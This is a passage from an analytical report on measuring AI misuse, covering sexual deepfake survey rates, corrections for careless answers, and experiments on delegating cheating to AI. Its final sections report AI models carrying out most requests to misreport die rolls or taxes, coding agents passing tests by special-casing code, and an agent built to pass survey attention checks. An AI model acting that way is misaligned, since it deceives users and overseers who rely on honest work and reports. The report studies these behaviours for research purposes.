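The British rate of 6.1% is also the least plausible. It is higher than the share of people in Crest's survey who had made a deepfake of any kind, and three-quarters of the equivalent share in the Turing survey. These results could still be consistent, because the 6.1% includes people who shared or threatened to share an image without making one, and some people may have altered a nude photograph without thinking of it as a deepfake. If the true British rate were 2.5%, the pooled rate would fall to about 2.6%.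 Rates this low are very sensitive to false answers. In the Turing survey, an average of 3.5% of respondents said they had seen political deepfakes that the researchers had invented for the questionnaire.

#### Whether the rate has risen

The two pooled figures, 1.8% and 3.2%, come from different sets of countries, so they aren't good evidence that sexual deepfakes nearly doubled between the surveys. The first figure covers ten countries, including Belgium, where the rate was only 0.3%. The second covers three, which the researchers chose because they had evidence of high traffic to deepfake pornography there.

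Only the US and Australia were in both surveys. The American rate was 2.6% both times, even though only the second survey counted photographs. The Australian rate rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. With at least 1,600 Australians in the first survey and about 2,400 in the second, that rise is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce, and the broader definition could account for the rest. The two surveys also used different companies to recruit respondents.

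Even a real increase would not show that more people were doing it each year, because both surveys asked what people had done since they turned 18, and such cumulative figures tend to rise even if the yearly number doesn't. The surveys were also closer together than their publication dates suggest. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* describes what appears to be the Google-funded project behind the second survey, and dates it to 2024. If that is right, the survey came before the wave of sexualised images that people made on X with the chatbot Grok, the subject of *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026).

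| Survey | What people said they had ever done | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sippy and colleagues | Made any deepfake | 1,403 UK adults, 2024 | 8.1% |
| Crest Advisory | Made any deepfake | 1,700 people in England and Wales, 2025 | 5% |
| Crest Advisory | Made a sexual deepfake of someone they knew | The same 1,700 | 1.6% |
| Umbach and colleagues | Made a sexual deepfake video | 16,693 adults in ten countries, 2023 | 1.0% |
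| Umbach and colleagues | Made, shared or threatened to share one | The same 16,693 | 1.8% |
| Second survey, from Hedrih | Made, shared or threatened to share an AI-generated sexual image or video | 7,231 adults in three countries | 3.2% |

### Motives and targets

Most of the reasons people gave in the second survey were trivial. People who made sexual deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off, and people who shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Money was a motive for 12% of makers and 20% of sharers.

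These percentages come from a few hundred people at most, and people have a reason to describe abuse as a joke. Interviews in *Sexualized deepfake abuse* (2025) suggest that perpetrators and victims explain the abuse differently. According to the summary in *AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026), perpetrators named curiosity as a motive and victims named money, while both groups mentioned a wish to cause harm and the approval of peers.

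If the survey answers are roughly honest, many of these people may be casual misusers. A man who wants to see what an app can do could well give up if it blocked his request, while someone who wants to ruin a former girlfriend's reputation has a reason to look for another app. None of these surveys tested this with a question about what people did when a tool blocked their request.

People who made or shared sexual deepfakes most often targeted current or former sexual partners. People who shared them reported sharing images of men (56%) more often than images of women (41%), but Crest Advisory cites a 2023 study in which women were the targets of 99% of deepfake pornography online.

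One possible reason is that studies of websites count videos, while surveys count people. The NPCC mentions one person who had posted more than 1,800 videos. Surveys also include people who sent a crude fake of a male friend to a group chat. Careless answers could also narrow the gap between the figures for men and women, because people who click at random choose each about equally often.

### Viewers

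In the second survey, 18% of respondents had deliberately viewed AI-generated sexual images, more than five times the share who had made, shared or threatened to share them. Men were 3.6 times as likely as women to have viewed such images (29% against 8%). The most common reason for viewing was curiosity, followed by sexual gratification and amusement. This report doesn't count viewing images made by someone else as misuse of an AI tool, but viewers provide the audience that some makers want.

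The 2023 survey found much lower rates of viewing, 6.2% for deepfake pornography of celebrities and 2.9% for that of ordinary people. These figures don't show that viewing tripled, because the researchers again asked only the 28% who knew something about the subject and counted everyone else as not having viewed any.

Crest Advisory's *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21% had viewed a sexual deepfake of someone they did not know, and 14% one of someone they did. However, Crest gave Ofcom counts of 243 and 160 people, which are only 14% and 9% of the 1,700 respondents. The higher percentages would match these counts if they were shares of the roughly two-thirds of respondents who had seen, or might have seen, any deepfake. The figures also include people who came across such an image without looking for it.

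### Teenagers and young adults

Both large surveys excluded anything people did before they turned 18, so they miss some of the best-known cases. In September 2023, teenage boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a Telegram bot to create fake nudes of dozens of girls at their school. Estimates for teenagers have to come from other surveys. Some of these count people who made a sexual image of a real person, some count people who made any sexual AI content, and some count people who know someone who did.

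Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) has the clearest figure for making sexual deepfakes of real people. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024. Two per cent said they had used technology to make deepfake nudes of someone else.

That 2% was 24 people, so their answers are only a rough guide. About three-quarters had made images of girls or women, and about a third had made images of minors. Their motives included sexual curiosity, revenge and pressure from friends. Seventy per cent had downloaded the app they used from their phone's app store. Thirty per cent had shared the images with people at their school, while 27% had never shared them with anyone. Studies of websites can't count images that were never shared, and reports from victims miss them too, because the people in them may never find out.

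In the same survey, 12% personally knew someone who had made or passed on deepfake nudes of minors while under 18. This is six times the share who admitted making any, but the two figures can easily both be right, because many people may know about one maker. If a share $p$ of young people are makers, and each respondent knows what $k$ others have done, the chance of knowing at least one maker is

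$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 2%, respondents need to know about only six or seven other people for the result to reach 12%. This assumes that makers are spread evenly, which they probably aren't, and the 12% also includes people who only passed images on. The calculation still shows why the share of people who know a maker can't be used as an estimate of the share who are makers.

Fowler, in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*, reports on a survey of 1,314 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Nearly one in five had made sexualised AI imagery or knew someone who had, and nearly two-thirds of this group said the images involved people they knew personally. Multiplying these shares gives about 12% who had made such images of people they knew, or knew someone who had. That is close to Thorn's 12%, although the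 questions and age groups differ. The share of teenagers who had made a sexual deepfake themselves must be lower, but these figures don't show by how much.

G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido analyzed a survey of 1,210 people in Spain aged 16 to 29, conducted in June and July 2024. The questionnaire asked about using AI or similar technology to create fake sexual content of "close people", such as relatives, friends and classmates. Respondents could answer that they had done it, that they had seen someone around them do it, or neither. The researchers counted only those who gave the first answer as having made such content. A second question asked about sharing in the same way.

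Older respondents were more likely to have made or shared such images, although the researchers had expected the youngest, those aged 16 to 19, to be the most likely. The likelihood was also higher among men, people who were not heterosexual and people on the political right, and lower among the better educated. The age result may partly reflect the word "ever" in the question, because a 29-year-old has had more years than a 16-year-old to make or share an image.

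The Spanish survey also asked about motives. One group of answers involved attention, trolling and flirting, and another involved not having thought about the consequences or not seeing a problem. These answers came from people who had committed any of several kinds of sexual abuse using technology, so they don't describe only people who made deepfakes.

### Calling it harmful and accepting it

Far more people tolerate sexual deepfakes than make them. In Crest's survey, about 25% of respondents either accepted or felt neutral about viewing, sharing, creating or selling them without the person's consent, both morally and legally. Yet 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. The two groups must overlap by at least 17% of respondents, so at least two-thirds of those who accepted or felt neutral about these acts also considered sexual deepfakes harmful.

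One reason is that "harmful" can mean anything from slightly to severely harmful. Most respondents thought other crimes, such as phone theft, did more harm. A person can agree that a fake nude does some harm and still think it is too minor for the law to deal with. Only 14% knew what the law on deepfakes was. Some people also see making a deepfake as wrong without seeing it as harmful. One 13-year-old boy told Thorn, "Of course it's wrong to make deepfake nudes but ultimately it's fake."

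The 25% also includes people who chose "neutral", which can mean indifference, uncertainty or not wanting to think about the question, so it does not show that a quarter of people see nothing wrong with sexual deepfakes. The NPCC gives the breakdown for one scenario, in which someone makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells them about it, and shares it with others after an argument. Thirteen per cent said this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and another 9% were neutral.

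People's judgments also depend on the act. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, described different cases to the 7,231 people in the second large survey. Respondents condemned sexual deepfakes strongly overall, but were less severe when the target was a celebrity rather than an intimate partner, or when the maker kept the image for personal use. In the ten-country survey, people likewise thought viewing deepfake pornography deserved punishment less than sharing it did. A single question about whether sexual deepfakes are harmful misses these distinctions, and people may have the worst cases in mind when they answer it.

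Crest's survey also measured attitudes, willingness and conduct in the same sample, which is rare. It found 79 people who had made a deepfake and 182 who had not but said they would. Of those 182, 51 wanted to make a sexual deepfake of someone they know. They were 3% of all respondents, nearly twice the 1.6% who had already made one. Together, the two groups were 4.6% of the sample, less than a fifth of the share who were accepting or neutral. Of these figures, the 4.6% is the closest to a measure of willingness, although it leaves out people who had made only other kinds of deepfake and would also make a sexual one. The 51 could have acted already if they had wanted to badly enough, since apps for making sexual deepfakes were easy to find. Some may have lacked a reason or the confidence to try, and others may never do it.

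## Correcting survey figures for careless, joking and dishonest answers

Surveys about political falsehoods and sexual deepfakes count everyone who answers yes, including people who didn't read the question, and miss people who have done these things but deny it. These errors push the rate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. When an act is rare, even a few careless yeses can outnumber the truthful ones.

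### Why people say yes when the answer is no

Most of these surveys used online panels whose members earn money or rewards for each questionnaire, so some answer as fast as they can. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a test of such a panel, which people join through advertisements and similar routes instead of being randomly selected. In February 2022 the researchers asked its members whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The real share of Americans with this licence rounds to zero, but 12% of adults under 30 said they had one, as did 24% of people who said they were Hispanic.

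Pew suggests that some people claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions that would otherwise disqualify them from the reward. If an opt-in survey shows that young adults misuse AI more than anyone else, some of the respondents counted as young may be older people who are answering insincerely.

Other respondents read the question but tend to agree with whatever they are shown, especially when they are confused or have no opinion. Survey researchers call this *acquiescence bias*. The finding that 14% of Americans share political information they believe may be false came from an agree/disagree question, the format most prone to this bias.

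Littrell and colleagues, who ran that survey, also cite research showing that respondents sometimes endorse an idea they oppose because it is funny or signals which group they belong to. Joke answers matter most in small surveys of teenagers. Thorn's figure of 2% for making deepfake nudes rests on 24 people, so if twelve of them were joking, the rate without them would be about 1%.

### Why people say no when the answer is yes

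Shame and fear of punishment lead people to hide misuse. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* reports on an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. Sixty per cent said they used AI tools, but 90% thought the average student did. Students may have been hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. The Hechinger Report describes a separate survey in which students said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy, and one thought others were afraid of expulsion. Where making a sexual deepfake is illegal, respondents who have made one would have to admit to a crime to answer honestly.

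Some people sincerely answer no because they don't regard what they did as misuse. Kapoor, interviewing a researcher for UC Berkeley News, mentions the researcher's finding that students can't always tell which uses of AI count as cheating. A man who put a friend's face on a naked body for a laugh may not think of the result as a sexual deepfake, in which case promising him anonymity would not change his answer.

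### A formula for the correction

A simple model includes both kinds of error:

$$\text{observed rate} = c \times a + (1-c) \times t \times h.$$

Here $c$ is the share of respondents who answer carelessly, $a$ is the chance that a careless person says yes, $t$ is the true rate, and $h$ is the share of people who did it and admit it. Jokers count as careless, since their answers don't depend on the truth either. The model assumes that careless people misuse AI about as often as everyone else. Rearranging it gives the rate of honest admissions among careful respondents:

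$$t \times h = \frac{\text{observed rate} - c \times a}{1-c}.$$

Nobody measured $c$ or $a$ in the surveys about falsehoods and deepfakes, so the values below are assumptions.

Suppose that 10% of respondents were careless in the survey where 14% reported sharing doubtful political information. Two of the five possible answers counted as a yes, so careless respondents clicking at random would say yes 40% of the time and contribute 4 of the 14 percentage points. The other 10 points would come from the careful 90% of the sample, so about 11% of careful respondents would have said yes.

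The same method has a much larger effect on the 3.2% who said they had made, shared or threatened to share an AI-generated sexual image. If careless people say yes half the time, the corrected rate is about 2.2% when they make up 2% of the sample, about 0.7% when they make up 5%, and zero when they make up 6.4%. For the political figure, the same increase from 2% to 5% would lower the corrected rate only from 13.5% to 12.6%.

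The estimate of the true rate also depends on how many of the people who misused AI admit it. The last two columns of the table show the estimate if 80% or 40% of them do. Researchers using the list experiments described below have found roughly this range for other kinds of AI use.

| Survey rate | Careless share, $c$ (assumed) | Chance of a careless yes, $a$ (assumed) | Honest admissions, $t \times h$ | True rate if 80% admit it | True rate if 40% admit it |
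|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 10% | 40% | 11.1% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| 3.2% | 2% | 50% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 3.2% | 5% | 50% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Under these assumptions, the true rate for sexual deepfakes could be from about 1% to nearly 6%. This range may be too narrow, because 50% could be too low for $a$. The 3.2% includes anyone who reported at least one of three acts, and a person who answers three yes/no questions at random will say yes to at least one 87.5% of the time.

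Research on political violence shows how much the answer options matter. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021), in *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, argue that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates. When they asked about specific crimes instead, their median estimate of support was 2.9%, against 18.5% in earlier work, according to the Polarization Research Lab. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* explains that the usual scales had no "don't know" option and counted four of the five possible answers as accepting violence. Someone with no opinion who picked an answer at random would therefore appear to support violence 80% of the time. If a fifth of respondents did that, a true rate of 2.9% would come out at about 18%. Careless answers could therefore account for the whole difference, but the more specific questions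 may also have contributed.

### What the 14% figure might mean

The 2022 survey on sharing doubtful political information is a good test case because the researchers published so many of its results. It also asked respondents to rate their warmth towards various people and groups from 0 to 100. People who agreed more strongly that they share such information tended to feel slightly warmer towards Donald Trump (a correlation of 0.14) and towards Joe Biden, the Republican Party and the Democratic Party (all 0.13). The correlations were much stronger for warmth towards Vladimir Putin (0.40) and towards the Proud Boys and white nationalists (both 0.42).

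One explanation is that these people really are antisocial. Littrell and colleagues defend their measure partly by noting that it correlates with other answers as theory predicts. It correlated at 0.53 with saying mean things on social media "just for kicks", 0.43 with manipulating others and 0.35 with using deceit to get one's way. They add that self-reports measure complex psychological traits reliably and sometimes predict real outcomes better than behavioural tests. They also note that their figure could be too low, since people who spread falsehoods might lie about it in a survey.

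The other explanation is careless answering. People who move a slider at random will give every person and group about 50 on average. Attentive respondents probably give Biden or either party a similar average rating, but rate Putin and white nationalists far lower. Random answers would therefore produce weak correlations with warmth towards mainstream politicians and strong ones with warmth towards widely disliked groups, as in the survey. Real hostility could explain the warmth towards extremists, but it doesn't easily explain why the same people liked both Trump and Biden more than others did. The correlations with meanness and manipulation don't show which explanation is right either, because those traits were also measured with agree/disagree statements that most people rejected.

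A habit of agreeing can't be the only explanation. People who agree with everything would have agreed that they closely follow government and current events, as 63 per cent of respondents did, yet agreeing with that statement had almost no correlation with sharing doubtful information. Random clickers would agree with it less often than other people, so a mixture of the two habits could produce a correlation near zero. A real trait unrelated to following the news could also produce one.

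The appendix by Littrell and colleagues contains something like a trick question. In it, 7.2% of respondents say they get news from 8Kun, a fringe message board, at least several times a week. That would be almost 19 million American adults, which is hard to believe. Two of the five possible answers mean at least several times a week, so people clicking at random would choose one of them 40% of the time. If nearly all of the 7.2% were clicking at random, about 18% of the sample was careless, even after the researchers had removed people who failed attention checks. With $c$ at 18% and $a$ at 40%, the 14% falls to about 8%.

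This estimate is rough, since some people do use 8Kun and others may have confused it with another site. But it suggests that about 8% to 11% of careful respondents agreed with the statement, without adjusting for people who falsely denied it. Real antisocial traits and careless answers probably both contribute to the correlations.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by adding a reversed statement, such as "I never share political information that I think may be false". Habitual agreers would agree with both statements, while people who really share doubtful stories would reject the reversed one. Researchers could also ask about the submarine licence, remove everyone who claims to have one, and repeat the analysis. If the correlation with liking Putin remained, the antisocial explanation would be much stronger.

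### Attention checks, bots and AI agents

An attention check is a question with an obvious correct answer, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree". It is easy to add and removes some careless respondents. It also removes honest respondents who lost concentration once, and it doesn't catch jokers, because they have read the question.

Attention checks are now also poor at detecting AI respondents. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as an invented person (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*). The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials and matched its reading speed, typing errors and vocabulary to the invented person's education.

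Agents that can do this may still be rare in survey panels. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Andrew Gordon and colleagues examined about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. On a thirteenth platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, they flagged about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged Mechanical Turk answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so Gordon thinks most came from scripted bots rather than AI. The panel company Prolific, which employs Gordon, paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objects that the company has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the tool.

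Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey's checks is much easier than remaining on a panel that tracks each member's identity, devices and history. Gordon is one of these researchers too, and another used to advise Prolific. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched Prolific workers' records with their ChatGPT histories and found that kind of help in 1% of 712,930 submissions. In more than half of those cases, the chatbot had supplied something personal or subjective, such as an opinion or a preference.

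The effect of automated answers on a misuse rate depends on the software. A scripted bot that clicks at random raises the rate, just as a careless person does. Westwood's agent strongly avoided the "need for chaos" statements and never endorsed two of them. Agents like that would answer no to questions about deepfakes and lower the rate, though Westwood could remove this tendency with a small change to the instructions. AI agents can't explain the 14% figure, because that survey took place months before the release of ChatGPT.

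### Invented items

Researchers can estimate the rate of false yeses directly by asking about something that never happened. The share of people who say yes to such a *placebo item* estimates $c \times a$, so researchers don't have to guess $c$ and $a$ separately.

The survey by Sippy and colleagues used invented political deepfakes, such as a recording of Liz Truss claiming an affair with Boris Johnson, to correct for careless, joking and dishonest answers. On average, 9.1% of respondents remembered seeing each of the real deepfakes, while 3.5% remembered the invented ones. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a true recall rate of about 5.7%, allowing for rounding.

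The same 3.5% should not be subtracted from the share of people who say they have made sexual deepfakes, which would reduce that share to zero. People can easily confuse one half-remembered video with another, but they are less likely to be confused about what they have made. A survey about conduct needs a placebo question about conduct, such as whether respondents have used a deepfake app that doesn't exist, with the same answer options as the real question and placed near it. This would add a little survey time, and the invented app's name might be similar to a real one.

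### List experiments

A *list experiment* lets people admit to something without telling the researcher that they did it. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive statement applies to.

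Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with 1,386 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. The four harmless statements were about having served on a class management board, having received a top mark, planning to take summer courses and planning to do a master's degree. One group also saw a statement about having used ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests. The average count was 1.821 without that statement and 2.058 with it. The difference is

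$$2.058 - 1.821 = 0.237,$$

so an estimated 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6% admitted it. If the list estimate is correct, about 40% of the students who had cheated were willing to say so, even though their university can expel repeat offenders.

A third group saw a statement about *intending* to cheat with ChatGPT. This time the list gave 21.6% and the direct question 22.5%, practically the same. Students may have been less afraid to admit a plan than an offence they had committed. A value of $h$ measured for past conduct may therefore be quite wrong for stated willingness.

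The method works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the harmless ones, and if they report their counts truthfully. If all five statements apply to someone, a truthful count of five reveals that they cheated. Nguyen and Goto tested for these problems and found no sign of them.

The main drawback of the list method is its imprecision. The 23.7% estimate had a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 37%. The direct question had a standard error of about 1.4 points, and matching that with a list would have taken about 22,000 students instead of 924. Measuring an act as rare as making a sexual deepfake would require a standard error of perhaps half a point, which would take about 170,000 people with this design.

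List experiments also don't remove careless answers. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so they affect the estimate as if half of them had said yes to the extra statement. If 10% of the Vietnamese students answered that way, the estimate should be about 21%, not 23.7%.

Sehgal and colleagues used a more efficient version of the list experiment in July 2026 to estimate what share of Prolific workers had ever used AI to help complete a study, whether or not the study allowed it. Each person in the list groups answered two lists, one of which included the sensitive statement, so everyone contributed to the estimate. The estimate was 14.2%, compared with 11.3% among workers asked directly, a difference that could be due to chance.

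But chat histories from a separate group of 408 workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, showed that 68% had used AI on a study. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT that often. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the surveyed workers had used AI on a study, three times the list estimate. Some of the gap may come from errors in classifying the chats, since each of the 408 had submitted about 1,750 studies on average and a single misclassified chat was enough to count a worker as having used AI. Other workers had probably forgotten asking a chatbot about a single question, or didn't consider it help. A list experiment doesn't correct for forgetting, because it is designed to protect people who are ashamed of what they did.

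### Randomised response

Randomised response protects people by adding chance to their answers. Each respondent secretly rolls a die. On a 1 they must say yes, on a 6 they must say no, and on any other number they answer truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission, but the researcher knows how many forced answers to expect:

$$\text{share saying yes} = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{4}{6} \times t.$$

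If 20% say yes, the true rate is 5%.

The die-roll method requires a larger sample than a direct question. With 2,000 people and a true rate of 5%, its standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Respondents must also follow the rules. An innocent person who rolls a 1 has to say yes to having made a sexual deepfake, and some will refuse. If one in ten of them refuses, the estimate falls from 5% to 2.5%.

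### Probability samples

A *probability sample* starts with random selection, so people can't join just to collect rewards. Pew recruits its own panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. In January 2024 it used this panel to repeat questions from an opt-in poll, which Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) identifies as an Economist/YouGov poll. In the opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's sample. The share of young adults who opposed legal abortion in most or all cases was also lower in Pew's sample, at 23% rather than 48%. The wording was identical, so how the pollsters recruited respondents probably explains most of the difference.

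Such samples are slow and expensive to recruit, and most are too small to reveal much about a rare act. If 2% of people had done something, an affordable sample of 1,000 would yield only about 20 reports of it, even if everyone who had done it admitted it.

Random selection also doesn't fix a badly worded question. *Life events and change in support for political violence* reports that, in a nationally representative survey, 32.8% of Americans in 2022 considered violence usually or always justified for at least one of several political aims, and 25.3% did a year later. Both figures are many times the 2.9% that Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues found when they described particular crimes to respondents.

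Follow-up questions are a cheaper way to find out what people mean by a yes. Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University used AI to ask respondents for more detail about their views on political violence. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) reports that far fewer people endorsed it than in recent polls. A survey on sexual deepfakes could ask everyone who says yes which tool they used, whom the image showed and what they did with it. People who had clicked at random would often have no coherent answer, but the extra questions might scare off some people who were telling the truth.

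## Testing whether people cheat for gain when AI does the work

Even a well-designed survey depends on what people say about themselves, so experiments on cheating instead give people a small financial reason to lie and record what they do. In the largest set of such experiments with AI, about 5% of people cheated when they did a task themselves. About a quarter told the AI to cheat when they gave it instructions in plain language, and about 85% did when they only had to turn a dial towards profit. The participants all came from the same online panel, so most of the difference must come from the task.

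### How a die roll measures lying

In the standard version of the task, people roll a die in private and report the number, and higher numbers earn more money. Nobody else sees the roll, so nobody can prove that a particular person lied. But a fair die averages 3.5, and a large group that reports an average of 4.2, an example from Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, must include some liars. If a share $d$ of the group would claim a six whatever they rolled, and everyone else is honest, then

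$$4.2 = (1-d) \times 3.5 + d \times 6,$$

which makes $d$ 28%. If the liars inflated their rolls by less, there must be more of them. Either way, the method needs no confession, because the false report is itself the act being measured.

Earlier studies linked lying about dice to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. That makes the task useful for comparing people and situations, but the share of people who lie about a die can't be taken as the share who would commit fraud.

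Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a version of the task in which the die appears on the participant's screen. Each person saw ten rolls and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Because the researchers knew the rolls, they could tell who had lied. Participants may have guessed this, and the researchers acknowledge that showing the roll on a screen tends to make people more honest.

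### Rules, examples and a dial

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported its own rolls. The other three handed the reporting to a simple computer program, which was not generative AI, and instructed it in different ways:

- *Rules.* People specified which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- *Training data.* People chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One set was accurate, one was sometimes too high, and one contained only sixes.
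- *A goal.* People set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that people in the last three groups could choose to report for themselves. The table shows how many were honest, with the range that chance alone could plausibly explain.

| Who or what reported the rolls | Honest people, both studies | Range, Study 1 | Range, Study 2 |
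|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A program following the participant's rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A program trained on data the participant chose | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A program given a goal on a dial | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

About half of the people who had a choice in Study 2 used the program, whichever kind they were offered, and the last three rows describe only that half. These volunteers did not cheat more than the people in Study 1, who had to delegate, which suggests that dishonest people were not especially keen to delegate.

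An estimate of misuse should include the people who turned the program down. Of the 200 people offered the dial, 99 used it, and about 83 of those asked for some cheating, which is roughly 42% of everyone offered it. The same calculation gives about 27% for the training data and 13% for the rules.

The scoring was also strict, counting only the "maximize accuracy" end of the dial as honest. People who clicked at random would therefore have been scored as dishonest six times out of seven, or 86% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed 85%. Random clicking can't be the main explanation, though, because it would have spread the answers evenly over the dial. In a later experiment with the same dial and labels, 31% of people chose the most profitable setting, about twice as many as chance would produce. But the 85% includes people who moved the dial only one step from accuracy.

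### Asking for it in plain language

The third study is the most relevant to misuse of generative AI because people mostly use these tools by typing requests. In it, 390 people wrote one set of instructions for a chatbot and one for a human assistant, and also reported rolls themselves. They then said what they had wanted each assistant to report for every roll. By that measure, 25% of the instructions were requests to cheat. GPT-4 classified 26% of the same instructions as requests to cheat, while human raters classified 40% that way, mainly because they saw partial cheating in more of them.

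Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a blunt instruction from a participant in a related tax experiment: "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." A participant in the die-roll task told the assistant to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Ambiguous instructions like the second help explain why the raters disagreed with the writers.

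All participants first watched short videos of an assistant following honest, partly dishonest and wholly dishonest instructions. The videos showed them how the assistants worked, but also that cheating was possible and that the researchers expected some of it. Without the videos, fewer people might have thought of cheating.

People were not significantly more likely to ask the chatbot to cheat than to ask the human assistant. *Replication Report* describes a similar result from an experiment on advice. Leib and colleagues found that advice encouraging dishonesty increased it by about 15%, and that telling people whether the advice came from AI or a human made no difference. The report reanalysed the original data, so it confirms the calculations but adds no new participants.

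Köbis and colleagues then replaced the die-roll task with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and had to declare their earnings. The researchers deducted 35% of the declared amount and gave it to the Red Cross, which most participants supported strongly. Of 993 people, the researchers excluded 41 as likely bots and 257 whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task. The remaining 695 wrote 1,390 instructions, of which 145 asked the assistant to declare nothing and 162 asked it to declare only part of the income. Together these made up 22% of the instructions, close to the 25% in the die-roll task.

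This time, people wanted the chatbot to declare slightly less of their income than the human assistant, an average of 82.9% compared with 85.0%. A gap of about two percentage points would matter to a tax authority, but it is weak evidence that AI makes honest people cheat.

In both tasks, 74% of participants said they would rather do such work themselves in future, including most of those who had asked the AI to cheat. Many of those who asked may be casual misusers who wouldn't seek out an assistant to cheat for them.

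### What happened to the requests

Separate groups of people acted as the human assistants and could earn a bonus for doing what the writer of the instructions wanted, but they still refused many requests. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human assistants fully carried out 42% of the requests for maximum cheating in the die-roll task, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. The gap remained when the researchers gave each type of assistant the instructions meant for the other, so it did not come from people writing differently to machines.

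In the tax task, when the writer wanted no income declared, human assistants complied in 26% of cases and the AI in 61%. Human assistants and the AI each declared the full income in 35% of cases. Most of the other human assistants declared part of the income, which the AI rarely did.

#### Adding instructions to be honest

The team also tested guardrails, which in these experiments were messages telling the model to behave honestly. They used three in the die-roll task:

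- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, which GPT-4 composed from values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic claim for their models
- a reminder that reporting a roll inaccurately is dishonest
- a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"

The researchers placed each message either in the system prompt, which a developer writes and users don't see, or at the end of the user's instructions.

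Without a guardrail, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for maximum cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Any one of the six guardrails made GPT-4 refuse most of the time. The other three models still usually complied, except when a ban on the specific lie came at the end of the user's instructions. That ban also worked best in the tax task, where compliance was lower to begin with. Developers can't easily write a separate ban for every possible lie, so this result is of limited use in product design.

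#### Newer models

These compliance rates come from 2023 and 2024 models and are now out of date. Three studies from late 2026 tested a related question, whether newer AI agents cheat on tasks when nobody has asked them to. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions in 60 coding episodes each. The agents cheated in 64% of episodes, nearly always by writing a special case into the code. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 100% for GPT-5.5. They also varied widely among models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of episodes, while Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in under 2%.

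*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports a similar spread, from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *CheatBench* (2026), adding "Don't cheat!" to the task often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it, much like the guardrails in the earlier experiments.

None of the three studies measured how often a model helps a user who asks it to cheat, and a model that never cheats on its own might still do so on request. But models, and versions released weeks apart, differ so much that a single compliance rate for "AI" would mean very little.

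### Why a dial might make cheating easier

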